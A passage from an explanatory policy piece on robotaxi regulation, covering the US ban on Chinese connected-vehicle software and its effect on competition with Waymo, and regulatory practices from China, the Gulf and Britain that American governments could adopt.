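### The American rule against Chinese software

Chinese companies cannot bring their robotaxis to the United States. In January 2025, the US Department of Commerce issued a rule banning the import and sale of passenger vehicles with automated driving or connectivity software from companies under Chinese or Russian control or jurisdiction. The rule applies to software from model year 2027 and to connectivity hardware from model year 2030. It also covers commercial operation, so a company cannot avoid it by keeping the cars and selling rides.

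The department is concerned that a foreign government could use the cars to collect data or interfere with them remotely. The Wuhan breakdown was apparently an accident, but it showed how much disruption 100 stationary cars can cause. A hostile government with access to a fleet's software might cause the same disruption deliberately.

Keeping Chinese robotaxis out of the United States weakens competition. Baidu priced its RT6 robotaxi at about $28,000 in 2024, while Morgan Stanley estimated about $125,000 for Waymo's Ojai. Over five years at 18 rides a day, those prices work out to 85 cents and $3.80 a ride. American passengers would not have received the whole difference, since a 100 percent tariff on Chinese electric cars would have raised the RT6's price to about $56,000, and the two figures may not cover the same costs. Still, a rival with cars at that price would put pressure on Waymo's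 fares.

Uber offers WeRide's driverless cars in Abu Dhabi and Dubai, but in the United States the rule requires it to find partners that don't use Chinese software. Waymo can still buy the Ojai's base vehicle from the Chinese carmaker Zeekr because, Waymo says, it installs its own driving and connectivity systems after the vehicle arrives.

The rule does not explain why New York or Boston has no robotaxis, because it does not restrict Waymo, Tesla or Zoox. It may affect how soon smaller cities get them. Without the rule, a Chinese company might have started in places that Waymo considers less profitable, as Pony AI did in Zagreb.

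### What American governments could copy

A technical requirement is the easiest practice to copy. In August 2026 China announced its first mandatory safety standard for cars that drive themselves, which requires simulation, closed-course tests and road trials before deployment (Cheng, 2026, *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles*). It takes effect on 1 July 2027. 数智研究社 reported that the version submitted for approval in June also required a car to handle a lost connection without relying on remote staff.

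NHTSA could adopt that requirement sooner than a general test of good driving, because American law requires standards to be objective. An engineer can cut a car's data link on a test track and measure whether the car leaves the traffic lane. California could add the same test to its permit requirements without waiting for the federal government. The test would address the Wuhan breakdown and part of what went wrong in San Francisco.

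The Gulf's single authority does not fit American federalism, but a state could match its speed by combining its own approvals. California's two agencies could review a single application at the same time, with a common deadline. This could have removed much of the nine-month wait between their approvals of Waymo's latest expansion while keeping both agencies' safety conditions.

Britain's act offers a possible compromise on local control. A national authority judges whether the car is safe, and the local taxi regulator must agree to the service. San Diego's council wanted roughly this power. But it amounts to a local veto, which can last a long time, as it has in New York City, so an American version would need a deadline and a duty to give reasons. The act also makes it a crime for a company to withhold certain safety information from the regulator, and provides for inspectors who investigate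 incidents to find causes rather than assign blame. The National Transportation Safety Board already does the inspectors' job in the United States, but it investigates only a few robotaxi cases.

China's nationwide freeze is a poor model. It stopped companies whose cars had not failed. Officials never published its terms, and the public still does not know what their review found. A regulator who suspects an industry-wide fault can instead order every operator to run the same test and publish the results, then suspend only the fleets that fail.
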